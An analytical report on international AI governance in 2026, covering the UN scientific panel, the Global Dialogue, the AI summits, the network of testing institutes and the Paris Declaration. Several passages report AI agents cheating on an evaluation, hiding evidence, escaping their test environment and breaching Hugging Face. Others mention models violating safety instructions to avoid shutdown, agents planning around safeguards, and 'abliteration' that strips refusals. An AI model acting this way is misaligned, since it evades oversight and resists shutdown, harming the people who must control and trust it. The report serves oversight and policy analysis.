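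Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. Even government experts who have it mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and developers largely design the safety tests themselves. The Panel finds that assurance in AI largely depends on the developer's goodwill, whereas independent bodies assess medicines and aircraft to a common standard.

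Much of the report concerns other matters, including schools, farming, children's rights and the thousands of languages in which AI works poorly. On jobs, the Panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but also Danish data showing almost no effect. This breadth gives every government some reason to read the report. The report is less useful to a government trying to work out how long it has to prepare for AGI, because the Panel expects self-improving agents in the "long term" but doesn't say when that is.

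The report also shows signs of haste. The Panel states in its summary that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the figure in the body of the report is roughly 60%, covers only the United States and starts from 1940. The Panel also describes a 1,000% rise in monthly security fixes for the Firefox browser, but the increase it reports, from 20 to 30 a month up to 423, is at least 1,300%. Neither error affects a conclusion. Outside reviewers might well have caught both, but the Panel planned to consult external experts more widely only after publication.

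The *Preliminary Report* came out five days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva, so governments had little time to absorb it before they discussed it. On the report's web page, the Panel offered the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French.

### Acting before proof

The Panel describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act now on thin evidence may restrict the wrong thing, but if they wait, better evidence may arrive too late to be of use. According to Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*, Bengio said at the launch that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or in the hands of malicious users.

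The dilemma is worst where the harm cannot be undone. If AI is pushing young people out of work, statisticians should see it within a few years, and governments can still respond, though some workers will already have suffered. With biological weapons, however, the most convincing proof of the danger would be an attack. The Panel reports that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to make and use engineered pathogens, but that scientists still poorly understand how large the danger is. Similarly, once a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) for anyone to download and run, nobody can recall them if the model turns out to be dangerous.

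There is also a reasonable case against acting early. The Panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to voluntary codes, and found that few include a way to measure whether they work in practice. A government that acts early is therefore guessing about both the risk and the remedy, and a bad rule can be hard to remove once companies and officials have built their routines around it.

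That is a good argument against detailed, permanent restrictions. It is much weaker against measures that would themselves produce evidence, such as independent testing and incident reports, because these would be worth having even if the risk proved small. The Panel considers the dilemma serious but not insurmountable. It mostly suggests measures of this kind, including more realistic tests, better methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release.

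At the launch, Guterres told governments "Do not wait", and Ressa said the world could no longer claim it didn't know. But knowing about a risk has not always been enough to prevent it. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) reports that when Bengio was asked in February 2026 what had changed since the previous year, he pointed to the rapid rise of AI agents that run for long periods, use credentials and the internet, and interact with one another. Five months later, OpenAI's agents did all of these things when they broke into Hugging Face.

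### The first thematic brief

The Panel devoted its first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, to that breach. Bengio said that researchers had long expected loss of control to become possible when three conditions met:

1. an AI system has a misaligned goal, meaning one that conflicts with what people intend;
2. it is capable of pursuing that goal;
3. its environment allows it to.

In this case the agents were trying to cheat on an evaluation and hide the evidence. They were skilled enough to escape their test environment, and weaknesses in OpenAI's network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response gave them the opportunity.

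The Panel distinguishes misalignment from ordinary error. A system that makes mistakes because it lacks knowledge will usually improve as it becomes more competent, but one that is pursuing the wrong goal may get worse, because better planning helps it reach that goal. If the Panel is right, developers cannot count on misalignment going away as their models improve. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the Panel's passage on this distinction at length.

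The route to loss of control requires all three conditions, so removing any one of them should block it. The environment is the easiest to change because companies already know how to isolate networks and protect passwords. The other two are harder because nobody can reliably ensure that training produces only the intended goals, and developers are competing to make systems more capable. However, the Panel doubts that a secure environment will be enough for long, since future agents may understand their safeguards and plan around them.

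The Panel concludes that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents, particularly more capable ones. On the web page for its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, it adds that failures can cross company and national borders, and that no company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. This is a strong reason to pool incident reports.

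The brief gives no estimate of how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, though the Panel does not treat that uncertainty as a sign of safety. The brief also makes no recommendations, but presents practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options. The caution about numbers is understandable, since a single incident is a poor basis for estimating a probability. But a finance minister deciding how much to spend on prevention needs at least a rough range. If the Panel won't give one, the minister will have to rely on forecasters who have less authority and whose estimates differ by decades.

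### Who approves the text

In 2024, the UN's advisers proposed modeling the new body on the IPCC, the climate panel, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). The Assembly kept the idea of a standing scientific body but dropped the IPCC's most distinctive procedure, in which governments approve each report's summary line by line.

In this respect the Panel is closer to the International AI Safety Report, a series that Bengio also chairs and that the governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. Its advisory panel included nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

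| | The Panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Climate change |
| Who decides the final text | The 40 members | The experts, led by the chair | Scientists write the report, and governments approve its summary line by line |
| Time between main reports | About a year | About a year | Usually five to seven years |
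| Faster product | Thematic briefs | Shorter updates, two of them between the 2025 and 2026 editions | Special reports, which can take almost three years |

At an IPCC approval session, government delegates go through a report's summary sentence by sentence until none of them objects. The scientists who wrote the report attend and can refuse wording that their evidence doesn't support. A government that has accepted a sentence finds it awkward to dispute the science later, so negotiators can start from findings they already accept.

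Requiring governments to approve a report's summary can remove useful information. In Berlin in 2014, governments cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from a summary, though they stayed in the full report. Governments may also approve a summary and later decline to endorse the report. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a special report on global warming of 1.5°C. Two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would not let a climate conference "welcome" the report.

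If governments had to approve the Panel's text line by line, the United States and China could each block sentences about their own companies, and the Panel would probably not yet have published its brief on OpenAI. The drawback of the Panel's independence is that no government has committed itself to any of the findings, and the United States can point out that it voted against the Panel's appointment.

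Speed and candour matter more than government approval in a warning, but approval becomes important if a treaty relies on the Panel's findings. If a treaty's duties began when a model crossed a capability threshold, the parties would have to agree in advance on who decides when a model has crossed it, and a report none of them had accepted would be a weak basis for that decision. The Panel could perhaps keep publishing its briefs without government approval, while governments approved a short statement of agreed facts every few years. The risk is that governments would then treat anything missing from the statement as unproven.

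### Whether the Panel can keep up

The Panel's next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, ten months after its preliminary report. If the length of task that AI agents can handle keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will have grown by a factor of 2.7 to 5.7 by then. Parts of the preliminary report were already out of date when it appeared in July. The Panel cited a benchmark on which agents beat human researchers at AI engineering tasks of up to two hours, but warned that, because of later progress, this result was a lower bound on what agents could do.

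The United Nations answers this concern by pointing to the regular assessments and thematic briefs that the Panel publishes as AI evolves. The first brief supports this answer, since it appeared 67 days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach and only 26 days after OpenAI and METR published their detailed accounts. The second interval is the fairer measure of the Panel's speed, and it meets the standard of reporting within weeks. Loss of control was not among the examples of future topics the Panel gave in July, which included the environment and child safety, so the Panel can evidently change its plans at short notice.

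An annual report is still adequate for things that change slowly, such as which countries have the most computing power. The briefs can cover faster developments, but only once the facts are public.

The IPCC can use atmospheric measurements that scientists make without the cooperation of oil companies, whereas much of the best evidence the Panel needs on frontier AI belongs to the companies under study. The Panel's preliminary report drew on laboratory experiments for its example of AI systems that violate safety instructions to avoid shutdown. By then, OpenAI's agents had been getting around network restrictions since May, but the public did not know. When the Panel later wrote about the breach, it relied on company disclosures, wider research and METR's investigation of a single week.

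The Panel does not currently meet the standard on access. Guterres has encouraged experts from frontier companies and AI safety institutes to engage with it, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* (2026), but they are free to decline. Companies could show unpublished results to a few members in confidence and let the Panel publish its conclusions. Governments would then have to trust findings they couldn't check, much as readers of METR's redacted study of Anthropic do. American companies, and probably the US government, would also hesitate to share sensitive results with a body that includes members from China and Russia.

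### Two reports with the same chair

The overlap with the International AI Safety Report helps the Panel, which had about three months to write its preliminary report and could draw on that recent review by more than 100 experts. The Panel's report is also meant for a wider audience. Only 29 countries nominated advisers for the Safety Report, while the Panel's co-chairs describe their report as a common baseline for governments everywhere, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

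But governments should not treat the two reports as independent confirmation of each other. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the Panel cites the Safety Report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma and the finding that safety assurance depends on developers' goodwill. A mistake in the Safety Report could easily carry over into the Panel's report, and a government that distrusts Bengio's views on loss of control has an excuse to ignore both. Merging the reports would leave governments with only one assessment. Keeping both under different leaders would be better, because agreement between them would then count for more.

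## How states negotiate over AI

The Panel presents its findings to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN forum where governments discuss how to respond. What such talks can achieve depends on the kind of text they can produce. A chair's summary records what the chair heard, and no government has to agree with it. A declaration has the support of the governments that endorse it, but they can ignore it without breaking international law. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, once enough have done so. Nearly every text governments have jointly produced on AI is a summary or a declaration.

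### The Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes its purpose, which is to discuss cooperation, share lessons and hold open discussions on governance, so that AI serves the UN's development goals and narrows digital divides. That purpose does not include negotiating rules, and the Dialogue covers only civilian AI.

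The first co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, their countries' ambassadors to the UN. They consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that over half came from Asia and Africa. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Diplomats who want limits on frontier models therefore have to persuade many governments that first want skills, data and computing power.

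Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. Guterres told the opening session that 193 nations were taking part, but by the UN's own count at least 30 member states sent nobody.

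The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from the White House science office, to the Dialogue, where she spoke about adoption and economic growth. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, call this working-level participation. Aneja and Gupta describe the United States as outside or peripheral to the Dialogue. "Peripheral" seems fairer, since the United States did take part.

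In his opening speech, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate their risks. Few governments took this up. Their written statements offered very little on which forum should keep AI from endangering peace and security, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, but the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights. Universal access to AI was the theme that recurred across the statements.

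Tammsaar hoped the Geneva meeting would become AI's "San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference that produced the UN Charter. But the Geneva delegates had only two days and no text to adopt, while those in San Francisco had two months and a mandate to finish a text that had already been drafted.

López and Tammsaar published an 18-page summary on 8 September. It identifies four areas of emerging convergence, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

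- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access;
- divides in computing power, data and skills shape who can develop, govern and benefit from AI;
- human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout an AI system's life;
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work on this together.

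None of the four mentions frontier models, testing or loss of control. This is partly because Hugging Face disclosed its breach nine days after the Geneva session closed, so the co-chairs were summarising a discussion held before most governments had a reason to be alarmed. The co-chairs reported no convergence on institutions and noted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

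Aneja and Gupta object that the UN has no authority to turn the Dialogue into enforceable commitments, and that many of the harms discussed in Geneva were already well documented. They want the Dialogue to set clearer expectations for companies and governments, and to give regulators practical tools such as disclosure requirements and procurement standards. The second request is more realistic because a government can copy a model procurement clause without anyone else's consent.

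The next session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs are Ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. They have a harder task than their predecessors. They must hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The result will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. This would be the Dialogue's first agreed text, though not a binding one. UN negotiators usually seek consensus on such texts, so one determined government could hold out for weaker wording.

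The Dialogue's future is also uncertain. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which experts pointed out that the Assembly has mandated only one more session, while the Panel's members serve for three years. Unless governments renew the Dialogue, the Panel will lose the forum it reports to.

### Whether 111 countries were new to the debate

In Bridgetown in November 2026, Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva session had never taken part in AI governance discussions before, according to UA.News, which drew on UN News. Taken literally, this is wrong. All UN member states had already adopted the Global Digital Compact, which includes commitments on AI, by consensus in 2024. *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) records that participants from around 170 countries attended the ITU's AI governance dialogue in Geneva in July 2025.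 The count includes participants from companies and universities, so fewer governments may have been present, but hardly few enough to leave 111 newcomers a year later.

The figure probably comes from the UN advisers' 2024 finding that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent initiatives. In the South China Morning Post, the advisers described those seven as a sample of major efforts outside the UN, so a country could belong to none of them and still have discussed AI at the UN for years.

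Even on that narrower measure, the figures are hard to reconcile. If 118 of 193 states belonged to none of the initiatives, 75 belonged to at least one. If 111 of the 163 delegations in Geneva came from states that belonged to none, only 52 came from the other 75. At least 23 of those 75 states must therefore have stayed away, compared with only seven of the 118. It is hard to see why the countries most involved in AI governance would have been the most likely to miss the meeting. Guterres was right that most countries had little part in the main initiatives outside the UN, but the exact number deserves little weight.

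### The AI summits

The best-known talks outside the UN are a series of summits, each with a different host. Britain held the first, on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm.

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below a set threshold. Governments said they would work on shared thresholds for severe risks in time for the next summit, but that summit, held in Paris in February 2025, produced none. Its organisers had widened the agenda to jobs, culture and the public interest, and a working group of 29 states had spent seven months mapping the field. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, describes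 the group's approach as a broad lens. About 60 countries, including China, signed the final summit statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

India's summit in New Delhi in February 2026 shifted the focus further towards development, with safety as one of seven themes. Guterres told the delegates that a few wealthy countries or billionaires could not decide AI's future, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration, but it contained only voluntary measures. Over the series of summits, the number of signatories had grown as the commitments became weaker.

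Switzerland has offered to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The renewed focus on safety has so far happened outside the summit series, through the Nordic call in September, Macron's Paris appeal and the Bridgetown summit in November. The host largely sets the agenda, so Switzerland could bring safety back into the series, but the host after that could just as easily drop it again.

### The G7, the G20 and the OECD

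The G7 brings together seven rich democracies and the European Union. Its main work on AI is the Hiroshima AI Process of 2023, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, runs the system companies use to report how they follow the code.

France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce to the G7 summit at Évian in June 2026, where they discussed regulation and infrastructure with the leaders over a working lunch. Tanner and colleagues call the invitation unprecedented. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting minors online, and their talks on AI also covered supply chains and sharing information about incidents. The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, although officials had updated its reporting system only a month earlier. Less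 than four weeks after the lunch, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The OECD's 2019 AI principles are not legally binding, but their influence extends well beyond the organisation's members. The G20, which includes China, India, Brazil and the African Union as well as the G7 countries, endorsed principles drawn from them in the same year. A small group wrote the text and a larger one that included China then accepted it, although the principles were general enough to require little of any government.

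The G20 is far smaller than the General Assembly but includes both the United States and China. It works by consensus, and the country in the chair has great influence over the agenda. The United States, which chairs it in 2026, chose to focus on deregulation, energy and new technology. Britain takes over for 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to put AI at the forefront of the discussions, according to Libnanews (2026). He has also offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. Britain can use the chair to put frontier safety on the agenda, but any agreement would still need American consent.

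### A European treaty and a Chinese organisation

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, produced the only international treaty devoted to AI. Its Framework Convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed it. The convention takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. At the start of 2026 it did not have enough ratifications and was not in force.

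The convention would do little about frontier AI even if it were in force. It requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. China has not signed it, and the states that join can choose how to address private companies and need not apply its rules to activities that protect national security.

China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai a year later, as Tanner and colleagues report. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai. Officials still described its establishment as a work in progress that summer.

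The United States has also gathered a coalition. In June 2026 it and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring growth in AI, and 24 signatories have joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Neither government's coalition includes the other government, so neither coalition can set the limits that would matter most to both governments.

| Forum | Members or participants | United States and China | Do its outputs bind? |
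|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN member states | Both | No |
| AI summits | 28 countries at Bletchley, more than 80 endorsing in New Delhi | Both, though the US did not sign in Paris | No |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies and the EU | US only | No |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Both | No |
| OECD | 38 mostly rich countries | US only | Its AI principles do not |
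| Council of Europe convention | Council members and other states that sign | US has signed, China has not | Yes, on states that ratify, once in force |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories in July 2026 | China only | Its powers are unclear |

A forum ready to negotiate over frontier AI would include both leading powers, have a mandate to agree on a text, and let willing states go ahead when others object. The AI summits come closest, because a country that dislikes a declaration can decline to sign it without stopping the others. But the summits have no permanent staff or standing mandate, and if one of the two leading powers declines to sign, the declaration does not cover many of the companies it is meant to restrain.

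### Inclusion against speed

There is a case for letting the few countries that build frontier AI agree first, since a bargain between the United States and China alone would cover most of what needs limiting. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) acknowledges that the inclusiveness that gives the UN its legitimacy also makes it harder to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

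Governments have started small before. A former OECD chief of staff and G20 negotiator, writing in IPS Journal, recalls that they quickly created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s and the Financial Action Task Force against money laundering in 1989. They started from what the new body had to do, without waiting for an institution that fit perfectly. The article recommends the same approach to AI.

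But those founders were mostly allies facing a common problem. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for frontier AI, are rivals, and each sees the other as part of the problem. Their talks on AI have so far produced only a narrow agreement on incidents. The precedents show how fast the G7 could move, but China is not a member. An agreement that depends on one country is also fragile, however quickly the others reach it. The same article cites the 15% minimum corporate tax that countries agreed through the OECD in 2021, from which President Trump withdrew the United States in 2025.

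A small group would also have to decide whom to send. Central bankers and bank supervisors can work together in the Basel Committee, which sets banking standards, because they hold roughly the same job in each country. Few countries have an AI ministry, and a contributor to IPS Journal notes that those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies.

One argument for including every country is fairness. In Shanghai in July, Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or companies", as Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports. Frontier AI will affect people in countries that have no frontier developer, and their governments have had almost no say in it.

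The practical case for involving more governments in writing AI rules is that they have more reason to enforce rules they helped to write, especially if they received something in return. Wide enforcement matters because a developer that dislikes the rules could train its next model in a country that never agreed to them, and anyone can run a model whose weights are public. The example of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, weakens this argument somewhat. Most of the world now follows its standards, including many countries that had no part in writing them, because its members can make international banking difficult for those that refuse. The states that control advanced chips could apply similar pressure for as long as nobody else can make those chips.

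A small group is probably the better choice for a first agreement on frontier models, provided that it includes both the United States and China. The case for including more states will grow over time, because abilities that only a few companies have today will spread to developers in many more countries. The founders could prepare for this by letting other states join on equal terms and offering them access to AI in return, which most governments asked for in Geneva.

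The leaders behind the Nordic call have avoided committing to one forum. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said that he and his Norwegian partner would personally prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but he wanted to keep the options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was in charge. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said he would be very glad to see the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency take up the subject, since both groups are more focused than the UN, according to DCNews, which cites Politico for both remarks. This flexibility makes it easier for a reluctant White House to join, but it also lets governments in each forum leave the hard bargaining to another forum.

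## How frontier models are tested across borders

If governments negotiate a limit on frontier models, someone will have to check whether a particular model exceeds it. A few governments run institutes that test such models with the developers' consent, and the Panel found that most other countries lack the expertise to do so. Readiness would require a public test of every frontier model, with results that other governments can rely on.

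### An evaluation from start to finish

In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and published an account of the work, *US AISI and UK AISI Joint Pre-Deployment Test*. The model is long out of date, but the test shows how much of the testing process a developer controls.

Neither institute had a legal right to access o1. OpenAI had agreed in August 2024 to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The agreement was voluntary, so OpenAI could decide which version the testers received and how long they had it. How much testers can learn depends heavily on their level of access.

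| Access | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers, with safeguards on | What an ordinary user could get the model to do |
| A version with safeguards removed | What a criminal could do after getting round the safeguards |
| The model's written reasoning and the developer's safety monitors | Whether the model suspects a test, and which attacks the monitors miss |
| Further training, or the weights themselves | Abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out |

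Developers are most reluctant to share model weights, because anyone who stole them could run the model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes giving British testers versions of its system with some guardrails removed and letting them see the reasoning of its safety monitors. Testers with only ordinary access might have approved the system without finding its weak points.

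The institutes tested o1 on cybersecurity, biology, and software and AI development. It solved 18 of 40 public cybersecurity challenges (45%), while the best of the older models solved 14 (35%). If the 40 challenges are treated as a sample from a much larger set, the 45% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so a regulator could not confidently say whether o1 exceeded a limit of 40%.

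The number of attempts can matter even more. A model that has a 20% chance of solving a task in one try has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries. A hacker can usually try again, so the higher figure is often the better guide to the danger, but a developer could truthfully report the lower one. A technical standard for testing therefore has to specify the questions, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the scoring method.

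The institutes gave their findings to OpenAI before the release. Other governments could read the published report but had no right to the underlying data. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers, but it also means that governments such as Kenya's or Indonesia's have to trust the testers' results without being able to check them.

The tests set no failing score for o1. The British institute is not a regulator and does not certify any system as safe. If the testers had found that o1 could guide a novice through making a pathogen, they could have warned OpenAI and their own governments, and OpenAI would then have decided whether to delay the release.

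Testing before release can also come too late. OpenAI said an unreleased research model was the main cause of the Hugging Face breach, so a test just before launch would not have prevented it. Institutes would need access while a model is still in training or when employees first start using it. Developers have more reason to resist this earlier access because it exposes their plans as well as their products.

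### The network of institutes

The institutes cooperate through a network founded in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network does not include China, the second-largest AI power.

The members first called themselves the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, from the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes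 that year. The new name is accurate, because the members compare ways of measuring AI and do not supervise companies.

Their main practical work has been a series of joint tests.

| Date | Leaders | What they tested | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, invented answers and several languages | Small differences in method can change a score |
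| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Whether two publicly available models kept to safety rules in ten languages | Safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and automated scoring still needed human checks |
| July 2025 | United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan | Agents, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | Testers need to agree on how to test agents before they compare results |

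In the pilot, members ran the same model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and recorded their settings so that they could trace any differences. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes drew lessons about the procedure and did not use the scores to judge the model. The procedure matters because two laboratories that get different results from the same model cannot yet help a third government make decisions.

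For the second exercise, members translated thousands of prompts and checked how the models responded. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the aim as a shared way to test models across many languages. A government whose citizens mostly speak Kiswahili or Telugu has good reason to want this, since a developer's English-language results may overstate how well the model works in those languages.

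The third exercise was harder because an agent takes many steps and can fail at any of them. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the three problem areas. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The United States is not among the nine participants named by the UK AI Security Institute, which is awkward because most of the companies whose agents need testing are American.

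Members later met in Seoul and issued a document on best practice, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Governments need common methods for almost everything else they might want from testing. But at least the first two exercises used models that anyone could already obtain, so they were practice for the kind of test a government would want before a release.

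The network cannot stop a release, and neither can most of its members. The exception is the European Union, whose AI Act has since August 2026 allowed the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model for evaluation and to order the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. These powers apply only in the EU, though a developer might not find it worthwhile to sell one version there and a more dangerous one elsewhere.

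### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, some in Paris and others by video. They agreed on the text that the French presidency calls the Paris Call and that the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces in full. It contains three commitments:

1. Governments, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. They will concentrate on dangerous misuse, especially cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. They will publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository.
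2. Everyone involved in AI will be accountable according to their role. The signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Governments accept that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.
3. The signatories will share information and early warnings about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

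Developers also promised, without conditions, to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Their promise to support independent evaluators applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already decides what testers see could therefore keep doing so without breaking this promise.

The promise on shutdown is stronger. Developers will set up ways to restrict, pause or shut down a model, including during training and internal use, which is where OpenAI lost control of its agents. The promise covers only operations the developer controls, so it does not apply to copies of a model whose weights are public. The developers acknowledge the related risk of "abliteration", altering a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but do not commit to any particular remedy.

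Accounts differ on who signed the declaration. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reports that the Canadian Prime Minister's office lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The French communiqué in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) names the same nine as the countries whose leaders took part. The Dutch list may therefore have counted participants as signatories, which makes six the safer figure. Whether Britain signed matters most, because Britain coordinates the network that the declaration relies on for comparable methods.

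The Canadian list has ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list omits Sakana AI. Four civil-society groups also signed: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri. The declaration remains open, but no one else appears to have signed by late November. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion but that the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

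The declaration sets no deadline for the framework or the repository, imposes no penalty on companies that ignore it, and names no body to check compliance. CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, complained that it has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. CeSIA had made much the same complaint about the New Delhi summit in February, in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"). Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa told Global News, in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, that he had nothing against the text, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

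The lack of limits is a more serious weakness than the lack of a deadline, because a deadline for a framework without limits would achieve little. In one respect the declaration is weaker than the commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. The Paris signatories describe those commitments as groundwork but did not repeat the promise to hold back a model that was too risky. The French presidency therefore gives the declaration too much credit in claiming that it is the first to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response.

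Still, the repository would be new and useful. If ten developers published their results in the same format, a government with no laboratory could compare their models and notice when a developer stopped reporting. The signatories could do this without a new treaty, and it should be easy to tell a year from now whether they have.

### How a test could count in another country

A test result has force abroad only if another country's law or contracts attach a consequence to it. A government can do this most simply by barring models from its market unless they have a satisfactory test result, as the EU could. Macron's idea of tying market access to the Paris principles would work the same way.

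Small countries would find it easier to accept other countries' tests than to run their own. Under a 1958 agreement on vehicles, a country that approves a type of brake or headlamp under common rules can expect other participants that apply those rules to accept the approval without repeating the tests. The Paris signatories allowed for something similar when they referred to standards that national authorities "established or recognized". Barbados, for example, could recognise a British test instead of paying for its own laboratory.

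International standards can also gain legal weight indirectly, because World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where they exist. If the Paris framework or the network's best practice became such a standard, a government that wrote it into law would be better able to defend that law against a complaint that it merely protected domestic companies.

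All of this depends on whether one government can trust another's testers. Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) offer an answer in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, a proposal that they call jurisdictional certification. An international body would certify states, and each state would continue to regulate its own developers. The arrangement would work as follows:

1. The member states agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI, such as a licence for training very powerful models and independent tests before release.
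2. Each state puts the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the power to enforce them.
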